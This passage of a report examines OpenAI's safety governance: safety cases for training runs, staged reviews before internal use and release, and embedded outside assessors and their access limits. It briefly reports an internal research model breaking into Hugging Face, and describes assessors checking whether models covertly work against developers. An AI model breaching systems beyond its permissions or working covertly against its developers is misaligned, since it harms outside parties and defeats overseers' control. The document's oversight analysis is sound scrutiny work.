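OpenAI also extended its reviews to training, over which the old Deployment Safety Board had no authority. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It wants this documentation to grow into a "safety case", a full argument about the risks, backed by evidence, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in each generation of models, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous as those industries.

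OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The review before staff use is probably the most valuable addition. At that stage a model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's source code and employees' messages on Slack. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. If review were required only before public release, a model could do serious damage inside the company before anyone had to review it.

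The reviews are compulsory, but the reviewers' independence is less certain. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, may examine the decision at each stage, and the SSC oversees the process. The word "may" leaves room for decisions that the group never sees. Unlike a simple test, a safety case lets its writers choose which evidence to include, and a reader who knows less than they do may find a persuasive one hard to challenge. The writers probably want the run to continue, so the SSC would benefit from someone paid to argue the other side.

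OpenAI now also lets any employee propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This gives junior staff a formal way to bypass a reluctant manager. Whether they use it will depend partly on what they think happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

### Outside assessors on site

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems; Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks differ a good deal, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains.

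| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
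| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The first three could challenge OpenAI's account of its own safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, which may be useful but is weak oversight.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI approves the staff who come in and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can also ask for confidential information to be redacted before publication. Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the SSC. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like".

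NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo has a list of approved employees, and its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This restriction matters more after the dismissals, because an employee who fears for their job is unlikely to approach an assessor who then has to tell the company.

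Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

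OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This defence has some merit. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Apollo's new agreement does not let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and no law required OpenAI to accept any of these arrangements.

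But the pilot still falls well short of Altman's promise. One limit is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model that broke into Hugging Face. If Transluce had been on site in June and found that model behaving dangerously, it could not have told the public.

It could have told the SSC, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may be the most important term in the agreement, because the SSC can delay releases but has no known investigators of its own, and OpenAI's managers otherwise control most of what it hears. Six weeks of work by one small organisation will do little to change that. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not yet agreed on the details.
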